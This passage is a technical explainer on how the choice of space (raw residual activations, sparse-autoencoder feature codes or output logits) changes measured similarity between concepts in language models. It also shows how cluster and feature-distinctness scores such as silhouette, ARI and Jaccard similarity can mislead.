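# Choosing the space in which to look for concepts in a neural network: raw activations, sparse features or output logits

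## What changes when the same concepts are viewed in a different space?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by studying the lists of numbers it produces from each input. To say whether two concepts are similar, opposed or unrelated inside the network, they first have to choose a representation space, which is a set of coordinates with a way of measuring distance and angle. Work on language models mostly uses three spaces. The first is the raw activations, meaning the numbers as the network produces them. The second describes the activations as strengths of features from a large learned dictionary, and the third uses the scores that the activations lead to at the output. The choice matters because the same two concepts can be nearly identical in one space and exact opposites in another, even when both measurements are correct.

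### Inside a transformer

These language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

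Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, write one round of updates in a form equivalent to

$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x' = h + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h)),$$

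where Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of those numbers separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The unembedding matrix comes after the last layer and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final residual vector is that token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Researchers sometimes apply the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation instead, a technique called the logit lens.

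The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that the neurons before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

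Researchers began by studying individual neurons, but this worked poorly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), reports that attention heads are mixed in much the same way and that whole layers are too coarse. If neurons, attention heads and layers are the wrong units, researchers have to find other units inside the activation vectors.

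### Concepts as directions

The usual proposal is that concepts correspond to directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave what is now called the linear representation hypothesis its popular form. Each feature $i$ (a property of the input, such as "is about cats") has a direction $W_i$. When features are present with strengths $x_i$, the activation is the weighted sum

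$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i.$$

Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The feature itself can be a very complicated function of the text.

The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Such analogies are less reliable than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on the analogy tests of its day but below 30% on a larger benchmark. The survey also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (linear classifiers trained to read a concept from activations) told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead probed for "my stone" versus "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%, so the network had looked nonlinear only because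 they had first picked the wrong concept.

The linear representation hypothesis is almost certainly false if it means that every feature is a direction, since some models arrange the days of the week around a circle. If it means only that some features are directions, it is hard to see what could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. That seems right, and it applies equally to claims about which concepts lie close together.

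A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store the extra concepts along directions that aren't at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

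The price is interference: one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. Sparse features make this tolerable because they are seldom active together. Once the represented features outnumber the dimensions, overlap is unavoidable, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) spells out for the same kind of toy model. So a moderate cosine between two concept directions may reflect related meanings, or it may reflect a shortage of room. (The cosine is the standard measure of angle: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions.)

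A concept can also have more than one direction within the same space. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the vector that a feature adds to the activation from the probe vector that reads the feature back out. To put numbers to their example of "cat" and "happy", suppose "cat" adds $(1,0)$ and "happy" adds $(1,1)$, so that the two are 45 degrees apart. The probe $(1,-1)$ has dot product 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second, so it returns the exact strength of "cat" and ignores "happy". The probe $(0,1)$ returns the exact strength of "happy" and ignores "cat". The added vectors have a cosine of 0.71 and the probes have a cosine of −0.71, so the angle between "cat" and "happy" is undefined until one specifies which vectors to compare.

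Reading features linearly also takes more dimensions than reading them nonlinearly. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2\log(m/k)/\log k$ dimensions are necessary and about $k^2\log m$ are enough. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a network could in principle hold features that no linear probe recovers accurately.

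### Sparse autoencoders, and why a dictionary is not a basis

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes a strength for every feature,

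$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, a unit vector in activation space. The list $f(x)$ is the feature code. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features.

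An SAE dictionary is not strictly a basis, though people often call it one. A basis has as many directions as the space has dimensions, and every vector has exactly one set of coordinates in it. An SAE dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than dimensions, so the same vector can be written in many ways. For example, in a plane with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$, the vector $(1,1)$ is one unit of each of the first two, 1.41 units of the diagonal alone, or any of infinitely many combinations of the three. If we prefer the description with the fewest active features, we choose the diagonal. Converting an activation into a feature code therefore differs from changing axes, because the result depends on a rule for choosing among descriptions.

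*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which that rule has a single right answer. Suppose that activations are sums of at most $K$ directions from some dictionary, that the directions are far enough from redundant for small combinations to stay distinguishable, and that the inputs produce a rich enough variety of combinations. Then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity (and equally free of redundancy) reproduces the activations exactly, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many features. The theorem does not show that language models meet these conditions, and trained SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately.

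Even when a unique sparse code exists, finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly for this reason. They worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

### What each kind of change preserves

Moving between spaces means applying a transformation, and different transformations preserve different properties. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), sets out the main cases. A rotation preserves all distances and angles. Uniform scaling preserves angles and multiplies all distances by the same factor. Adding a constant vector to every activation preserves distances but changes the cosines between the activations themselves, because it shifts them relative to the origin.

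An invertible linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so it generally changes distances and angles, but it preserves linear separability. If a probe $w$ reads a concept from $h$ and the map $A$ sends $h$ to $Ah$, the probe $A^{-\top}w$ gives the same readings on the new vectors. A direction $v$ added to activations becomes $Av$ instead. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress this difference because researchers routinely store probes and added directions as the same kind of array and compare them by cosine. They argue that this comparison can be meaningful only after choosing how to measure angles.

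The angles between vectors in a trained network can depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters. Rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, changes neither the model's behavior nor the cosines. Attention layers allow more freedom. Attention scores are dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, and in the plain form of attention, a matching map of the keys can cancel any invertible linear map of the queries. Two parameter settings can therefore compute the same function but give different cosines between the same two keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that such a cosine is a property of the parameters and provides no information about the function.

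One can reply that training produces one particular set of parameters, whose geometry is a fact about that model. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument. Because training itself is sensitive to stretching, it argues, a measure of similarity should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but not other linear maps. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry is a fact about the model, but add that anyone who wants to generalise from it must show that it is stable across training runs. That requirement is fair, but expensive to meet for large models.

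A projection drops some directions, so two activations that differ only along a dropped direction become the same point, and no later processing of the projected points can separate them. Looking at the logits of a handful of tokens is a projection in this sense, but multiplying by the full unembedding matrix need not be, because that matrix usually has many more rows than the residual stream has dimensions.

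A sparse nonlinear encoder can change which points are neighbours. For example, a single feature $\text{ReLU}(y-1)$ maps three inputs with $y = -3$, $0.9$ and $1.5$ to $0$, $0$ and $0.5$. The input at $0.9$ was closest to the one at $1.5$ on the original line, but in the code it is closest to the one at $-3$.

### One pair of concepts in four views

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the mean activation is $a = (10, 1)$ for one concept and $b = (10, -1)$ for another. The large first coordinate represents whatever the inputs have in common.

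In raw coordinates the dot product is $100 - 1 = 99$ and both vectors have length $\sqrt{101}$. Their cosine is therefore $99/101$, or about 0.98, which makes the concepts look like near-synonyms.

Subtracting the mean, $(10, 0)$, from the concept vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting the midpoint from any two distinct vectors leaves a pair that point in opposite directions, so this cosine isn't evidence that the concepts are opposites. If $n$ concept vectors have equal length after centring, their pairwise cosines must average $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.5 for three concepts and close to zero for a hundred.

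The third view uses an SAE with offset $b_d = (10, 0)$ and two features, which detect positive and negative values of the second coordinate $y$. The feature code is $(\text{ReLU}(y), \text{ReLU}(-y))$, so $a$ becomes $(1, 0)$ and $b$ becomes $(0, 1)$. Their cosine is 0, so the concepts look unrelated. The decoder directions $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ rebuild both vectors exactly, but have a cosine of −1. The same SAE therefore gives two different similarities, depending on whether we compare codes or decoder directions.

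Finally, a readout may take only the first coordinate, such as the logit of a token whose unembedding row is $(1, 0)$. Both concepts then have the value 10, so their cosine is 1 and the distance between them is zero.

| View | $a$ | $b$ | Cosine | Distance | What the comparison concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | 2 | How much of the whole activation the concepts share |
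| Common mean subtracted | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | How each departs from their average |
| Two-feature code | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | Whether the same dictionary features are active |
| First-coordinate readout | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Whether this output differs between them |

Other changes of coordinates can give other cosines. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten, an invertible linear map, turns the raw vectors into $(10, 10)$ and $(10, -10)$, which are at right angles. Whitening does something similar, using factors computed from the data to equalise the variance in all directions. Each cosine is correct in its own space, but it is misleading to report one as the similarity of the two concepts without naming the space.

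### Three questions a space can serve

For a researcher who wants to know what information is present, a probe is a better test than similarity in raw coordinates. In the example, the two concepts have a cosine of 0.98 in the raw activations, yet the rule "is $y$ positive?" separates them perfectly there, so high similarity is no evidence that a distinction is missing.

The choice of space matters most for how the information is organised, such as which concepts lie close together, form groups, or sit on a line or a circle. This is because the distances and angles between concepts change from one space to another.

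Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and note that a successful probe establishes only that the representation has formed. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, which means changing an activation along a chosen direction and observing the effect on the output. Von Rütte and colleagues found a large gap between the two when they studied "appropriateness" in chat models, defined as complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. Their best probes were right about 90% of the time in the later layers of Llama-2-chat and 85% in Mistral-instruct, although Mistral complied with 89.1% of all test prompts and Llama with 48.4%. When they pushed activations along the probes' directions, they could not elicit appropriateness and instead changed compliance in general.

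A failed intervention is not conclusive either, because the estimated direction may be wrong and the model could still be using the concept. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other concepts that happen to occur alongside the intended one.

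## How are cluster quality and the distinctness of features measured?

The example with four views compared a single vector for each concept. In practice, a concept appears as a cloud of activations, one for each input, and a dictionary may hold thousands of features. Researchers summarise these with scores, some measuring how well points cluster and others how distinct directions or features are.

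### Scoring groups by distance

The silhouette score applies to points that already belong to groups, whether the groups come from known labels or from a clustering algorithm. For point $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other points in its own group, and $b_i$ its mean distance to the points of the nearest other group. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score of the whole grouping is the mean of the $s_i$. It is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and about 0 when points are as far from their own group as from the next one. It is negative when points are closer to another group than to their own. A group with only one point has no $a_i$, so *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) follows the convention of giving that point a score of 0.

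Suppose two groups on a line are $\{0, 1\}$ and $\{4, 5\}$. The point at 0 has $a = 1$ and $b = (4+5)/2 = 4.5$, so its silhouette is $(4.5-1)/4.5 = 0.78$. The point at 1 has $a = 1$ and $b = 3.5$, so its silhouette is 0.71. By symmetry, the other two points have the same values, so the overall score, which is the mean, is about 0.75.

The Davies–Bouldin index uses group centres instead. If $S_k$ is the mean distance of group $k$'s points from their centre, and $M_{kl}$ is the distance between the centres of groups $k$ and $l$, then for $K$ groups

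$$\text{DB} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max_{l \neq k} \frac{S_k + S_l}{M_{kl}}.$$

A lower index is better, and there is no upper limit. On the line, each group has a spread of 0.5 and the centres are 4 apart, so the index is 0.25.

Both scores depend on how the points are grouped as well as on the space. *LASA* (2026) computes two silhouettes from the same hidden states at every layer of a language model, one with the states grouped by language and one with them grouped by meaning. When an algorithm finds the groups, the score also depends on how many there are. In *Recurrent Temporal Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Unsupervised Encoders for Biomechanical Movement Sequences* (2026), the silhouette fell from 0.247 with two clusters to 0.142 with twenty. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) tries six cluster counts between 3 and 100 and characterises each embedding space by its best silhouette,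 so the scores of two spaces can come from different numbers of clusters.

A modest positive silhouette score is hard to interpret. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports a mean silhouette of 0.204, with a range of 0.123 to 0.323, for clusters of language-model features on maths problems. In all 40 combinations of model and problem source, the clusters scored higher than each of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. But the clustering algorithm, k-means, forms compact groups, so it would normally beat random partitions even on data without distinct clusters. A convincing null model would have to run k-means on such data.

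### Separable without being clustered

We can give the four points a second coordinate unrelated to their class, so that the first class becomes $(0,0)$ and $(1,10)$ and the second becomes $(4,0)$ and $(5,10)$. The point $(0,0)$ is now $\sqrt{101} = 10.05$ from the other point in its class. Its distances to the points in the other class are 4 and 11.18, with a mean of 7.59. Its silhouette is therefore $(7.59 - 10.05)/10.05 = -0.24$, and the mean over all four points is about −0.26. A linear probe still separates the classes perfectly with a threshold of 2.5 on the first coordinate.

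| Points and grouping | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only, grouped by class | 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Both coordinates, grouped by class | −0.26 | 2.51 | 100% |
| Both coordinates rescaled to equal variance, grouped by class | 0.13 | 1.06 | 100% |
| Both coordinates, grouped by the second coordinate | 0.62 | 0.40 | 100% |

The silhouette score is based on distances, which add up the differences along every coordinate, so a low score means that the labelled distinction does not dominate the distances in that space. A probe may still detect the distinction easily, because it can use one direction and ignore the rest.

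Clusters can also exist without this kind of separability. If three compact groups sit at 0, 4 and 8 on a line, the silhouette is high, but no single threshold separates the middle group from the other two.

Low silhouettes are expected for graded concepts, because there are no gaps between neighbouring values. Two of the autoencoders in the movement study had silhouettes of only 0.077 and 0.080, but linear regression on the same encodings predicted the phase of the movement with an $R^2$ of about 0.80 on held-out data, where 1 is perfect prediction.

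### Agreement with known labels

If the true labels are available, one can check an algorithm's clusters against them. Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, call such checks external measures. Internal measures, such as the silhouette score, use only the points and their grouping.

The Rand index counts the pairs of points on which two groupings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both keep it apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for agreement by chance. If the groupings agree on $A$ of $T$ pairs, and random groupings with the same group sizes would agree on $E$ pairs on average, then

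$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{T - E}.$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. In the two-coordinate example, k-means with two clusters would split the points by the second coordinate. That split agrees with the classes on 2 of 6 pairs, fewer than the $10/3$ expected by chance, so the ARI is −0.5.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. One common version is

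$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U) + H(V)},$$

where $U$ is the label, $V$ is the cluster, $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information. It is 0 for the split just described, because each cluster contains one point from each class. Unlike ARI, this version has no correction for chance and can be high for a useless clustering. Putting each of the four points in a cluster of its own gives an NMI of 0.67 and an ARI of 0.

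In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) compared ARI with probe accuracy at each layer of image classifiers. The data were 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes. The clustering algorithm estimated how densely the activations were packed around each point and grouped points that belonged to the same density peak.

In ResNet152, a 152-layer convolutional network, the accuracy of linear probes rose almost linearly with depth. The ARI between the clusters and the 300 classes stayed near zero for most of the network, then rose from 0.02 at layer 145 to 0.12 at layer 148 and 0.4 at layer 151. So for well over a hundred layers, the classes became steadily easier for a linear probe to identify without forming separate clusters. The order was different in a vision transformer, where ARI began to rise some blocks before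 probe accuracy levelled off.

Doimo also measured the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its class. In Image GPT, a model trained to generate images without labels, this share reached 0.35 around layer 20, although the ARI was essentially zero in every layer. Images of the same class can be neighbours without forming a dense, separate group.

Clusterings with the same ARI can have different errors. At the output, both ResNet152 and the vision transformer scored about 0.55. ResNet152 had 354 clusters, close to the true number of classes, but they mixed the classes more than the transformer's did. The transformer had about 605 clusters, many of them small fragments of a single class. In VGG19, the ARI for animals versus objects dropped after a pooling step because the two density peaks moved closer together and the algorithm merged them, even though the step did not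 mix their members.

### Hallucinations that cluster and hallucinations that do not

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, applied cluster scores to hallucinations, which are false answers that sound plausible. They put 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning it relied on something the model had learned about the person. They called the other errors unassociated.

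| Compared with correct answers | Silhouette, LLaMA | Silhouette, Mistral | Davies–Bouldin, LLaMA | Davies–Bouldin, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 0.397 | 0.327 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Associated hallucinations | 0.002 | −0.001 | 14.22 | 25.25 |

For two groups, a Davies–Bouldin index of 14.22 means that their spreads add up to about 14 times the distance between their centres, so the groups overlap almost completely.

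Probes found a weak signal even where the silhouette score was zero. Cheang and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes on the last token's state reached 0.93 in LLaMA and 0.92 in Mistral for unassociated hallucinations, but only 0.69 and 0.63 for associated ones. The comparison with the cluster scores isn't exact, because these probes read the last layer and the cluster scores accompany plots of layer 25.

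Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the answer is true. The overlap between associated hallucinations and correct answers supports this. The clean cluster of unassociated hallucinations is weaker evidence, because the labelling procedure selected them for depending little on the name, so the wording that the prompts share dominates their states. They also tend to concern obscure people. In the LLaMA experiment, Wikipedia page views alone distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87.

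The difference affected how well refusal training generalized. LLaMA refused 82% of new unassociated hallucinations after fine-tuning to refuse that type, but only 33% of new associated hallucinations after fine-tuning on those.

### Why scores from different spaces are hard to compare

A silhouette score depends on dimension, sparsity and the choice of distance as well as on the concept. Comparing a score from raw activations with one from feature codes therefore doesn't, by itself, show which space the concept is better organised in.

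Suppose two classes differ by 4 units along one coordinate, and all $p$ coordinates carry independent noise with standard deviation 1. The mean squared distance is $2p$ within a class and $2p + 16$ between classes, so the silhouette is roughly

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2p}{2p+16}}.$$

This is about 0.25 for 10 dimensions, 0.04 for 100 and 0.004 for 1,000. The ideal linear probe is right 97.7% of the time in all three cases.

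Wang and Ye give the general result, building on a theorem from 1999. If the variation in distances becomes negligible relative to their mean as dimensions are added, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest tends to 1. With a fixed number of points, the silhouette then tends to 0. The effect depends on how many directions contribute independent variation, not on the total number of dimensions, since adding coordinates that are always zero leaves the distances unchanged.

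Sparse codes have a similar problem. If every input activates ten features at strength 1, one shared by its class and nine unique to that input, the squared Euclidean distance is 18 within a class and 20 between classes. The silhouette is then only $1 - \sqrt{18/20} = 0.05$, even though the shared feature identifies the class perfectly. With cosine distance (one minus the cosine), the distances are 0.9 and 1, and the silhouette rises to 0.10.

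*How deep is deep enough?* (2018) defines a separability score that first shifts and scales every coordinate to mean zero and equal variance. This removes differences of units, but a few rarely active features can then dominate the distances. A feature that fires with strength 1 on one input in 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so scaling it to unit variance turns each activation into a value near 100.

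Wang and Ye prove that using only spaces in which the score works well does not solve the problem. Even if the score ranks groupings correctly within each of two spaces, a worse grouping scored in one space can get a higher score than a better grouping scored in the other, because all scores may be higher in the first space. They recommend scoring all the candidate groupings in the same spaces and relying on spaces whose rankings agree.

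Interpretability researchers often keep the labels fixed and change the space. For these comparisons, probe accuracy on held-out data and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) are safer than a silhouette score because they count correct predictions or pairs of points grouped consistently with the labels, instead of measuring distances. The results still depend on the choice of probe or clustering algorithm.

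### Effective dimension

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a cloud of activations really occupies. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes, then

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $D$. With variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1, it is only 1.06, although the data vary in four directions. The ratio therefore counts the directions that hold most of the variance, and a concept stored along a low-variance direction hardly affects it.

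The usual estimate depends on how much data one collects. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for $P$ inputs, $Q$ neurons and a true value $\gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{estimated}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

With 100 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the standard formula estimates a true dimension of 100 as about 49. This bias arises because the formula includes terms in which the same input or neuron appears twice. Chun and colleagues remove most of it by averaging only over distinct inputs and neurons.

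Noise can push the estimate up instead. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's state over many contexts, which leaves some noise in every direction and makes the cloud look higher-dimensional than it is. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs, so it could easily distort a comparison of models. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the ratio from the covariance between them, since independent noise in the halves cancels on average.

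### How distinct are two features?

The simplest measure of how distinct two features are is the cosine between their unit-length decoder directions, $d_i \cdot d_j$. A cosine near 1 suggests that the features are duplicates, but a low cosine doesn't guarantee that they represent different things. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dictionaries whose decoder directions have only a few nonzero entries. A direction with 16 nonzero entries out of 1,024 can have a cosine of at most 0.125 with a direction spread evenly over all 1,024, even if the two features detect the same thing.

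That paper therefore compares the inputs on which features fire. If $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of inputs on which each feature fires and $n_{ij}$ is the number on which both do, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}.$$

Jaccard similarity is 1 for features that always fire together and 0 for features that never do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses it to look for redundancy among features that share a parent in a hierarchy. About 1,700 features in a dictionary for the image model CLIP had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling, as did about 700 in a dictionary for DINO, another image model.

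Jaccard similarity is low when one concept contains another that is much narrower. If an "animal" feature fires on 1,000 tokens and a "dog" feature fires on 50 of those, their Jaccard similarity is 50/1,000 = 0.05. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) also lists the overlap coefficient, $n_{ij}/\min(n_i, n_j)$, which is 50/50 = 1 in this case because the "animal" feature fires on every token where the "dog" feature does.

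Jaccard similarity also depends on how often the features fire. Two independent features that each fire on half of all inputs have an expected similarity of about 0.33, while two that each fire on 1% have about 0.005. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* therefore compares each feature with random sets of inputs of the same size.

Comparing rare features also requires a lot of text. If two independent features each fire on one token in 10,000, a sample of 10 million tokens contains 0.1 joint firings on average, so seeing none is weak evidence about how they are related. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) used 10 million tokens after comparing one set of similarities with those computed from 100 million tokens. The mean difference was only 0.00019, but that average includes only pairs that fired together at least once.

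*The Geometry of Concepts* finds that features with a higher cosine similarity also have more correlated firing, though the relationship is weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. This relationship may not hold with a different encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that selects features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Its dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they do not fire on the same input, so two features can have a high cosine similarity without ever firing together.

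### Salience, coverage and distinctiveness for parts of speech

A concept may also correspond to a group of features. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) measured such groups for 17 grammatical categories, including nouns, verbs and punctuation. They ran about 252,000 hand-labelled English tokens through LLaMA-3-8B and encoded the layer 30 activations with an SAE of 131,072 features.

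They first measured each feature's salience for a category. They trained a probe on the feature codes to tell the category's tokens from all others, with a penalty that drove most of the probe's weights to zero, and then ranked the features with positive weights from largest to smallest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that three other ranking methods produced largely the same top 100 features as one another for reasoning text. But most of those features responded to particular tokens or short phrases, so agreement between rankings doesn't show that the top features represent the intended concept.

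Coverage is the share of a category's tokens on which at least one of its top $k$ features fires:

$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some feature in } L_c^{(k)} \text{ fires on } t\big],$$

where $T_c$ is the set of tokens in category $c$ and $L_c^{(k)}$ is its list of top features. The size of the group, $k_c^\star$, is the smallest $k$ with coverage of at least 95%. It was 16 for adpositions (such as "of" and "in"), 34 for nouns and 60 for proper nouns. The groups together contained 498 features, and 12% of these belonged to more than one category. A feature may miss part of its concept because a more specific feature fires in its place, as *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates in a toy model, and this can make a group larger.

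High coverage on its own is easy to achieve, since a feature that fires on every token covers every category. Bondielli and colleagues therefore computed $M_{c,c'}$, the share of held-out tokens in category $c$ on which the group for category $c'$ fires, and defined distinctiveness as

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}.$$

They interpret $D(c) = 1$ as meaning that the group for $c$ fires only on tokens of $c$, but the formula gives this value when no other group fires on those tokens. For example, suppose the noun group fires on all nouns and all verbs, while the verb group fires only on verbs. Then the unselective noun group has $D(\text{noun}) = 1$, while the perfectly selective verb group has $D(\text{verb}) = 0.5$. To measure whether a group fires only on its own category, one would sum over the categories of token instead, ideally with a correction for how common each category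 is.

The mean distinctiveness was 0.27, compared with 0.06 if every group fired equally often everywhere. Dividing $M_{c,c}$ by $D(c)$ gives the average number of groups that fire on a token. The noun group fires with about two other groups on a typical noun, and the interjection group fires with about nine others on an interjection. Mean distinctiveness was 0.15 at layer 2 and 0.32 at layer 15, which looks like a doubling, although the study describes it as stable across layers. On simple test sentences, the groups detected 94% of the categories present (recall), but only 19% of their detections were correct (precision), partly because some features fire on the first token of any sentence.

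The groups contain most of the code's information about grammar. A classifier restricted to the 498 features was right on 87% of tokens, compared with 88% for the full code. Replacing all 498 with random features reduced accuracy to 24%. Raw activations from the same layer did better, at 92%, and the model's initial token embeddings matched the full code at 88%.

That last figure suggests that word identity accounts for a good deal. As a control, Bondielli and colleagues assigned each word form a random category and retrained the probe, which still reached 54% accuracy by memorising words. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role. That seems too strong, although the 34-point gap between the control and the real categories shows that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. They are more cautious about group size. A category with a few fixed forms, such as the coordinating conjunctions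 "and", "or" and "but", can reach 95% coverage with one feature per word and no general feature for conjunctions.

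## What does concept geometry look like in raw residual activations, and what distorts it?

Raw activations are a natural place to start because all computation after a given layer depends on the residual vectors that layer outputs. If a distinction is missing from all of these vectors, no later layer can recover it.

Studying raw activations also requires no auxiliary model, such as an SAE, whose training could add its own structure. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* that unmodified states therefore give a baseline for distinguishing structure the language model learned from structure the analysis imposed.

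Researchers have to choose a distance metric, a layer and a token position, and each choice can change the result. Coordinates unrelated to the concept can also dominate the distances between activations.

### When every pair of words looks similar

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in different contexts. This average, called anisotropy, would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

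A cosine means little without the average cosine between random words in the same layer. If two uses of the same word have a cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from its scores. This corrects the level of the scores, but because every score in a layer drops by the same amount, it doesn't change which pairs rank as most similar.

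Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked where the high cosines came from. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so coordinate $i$ contributes

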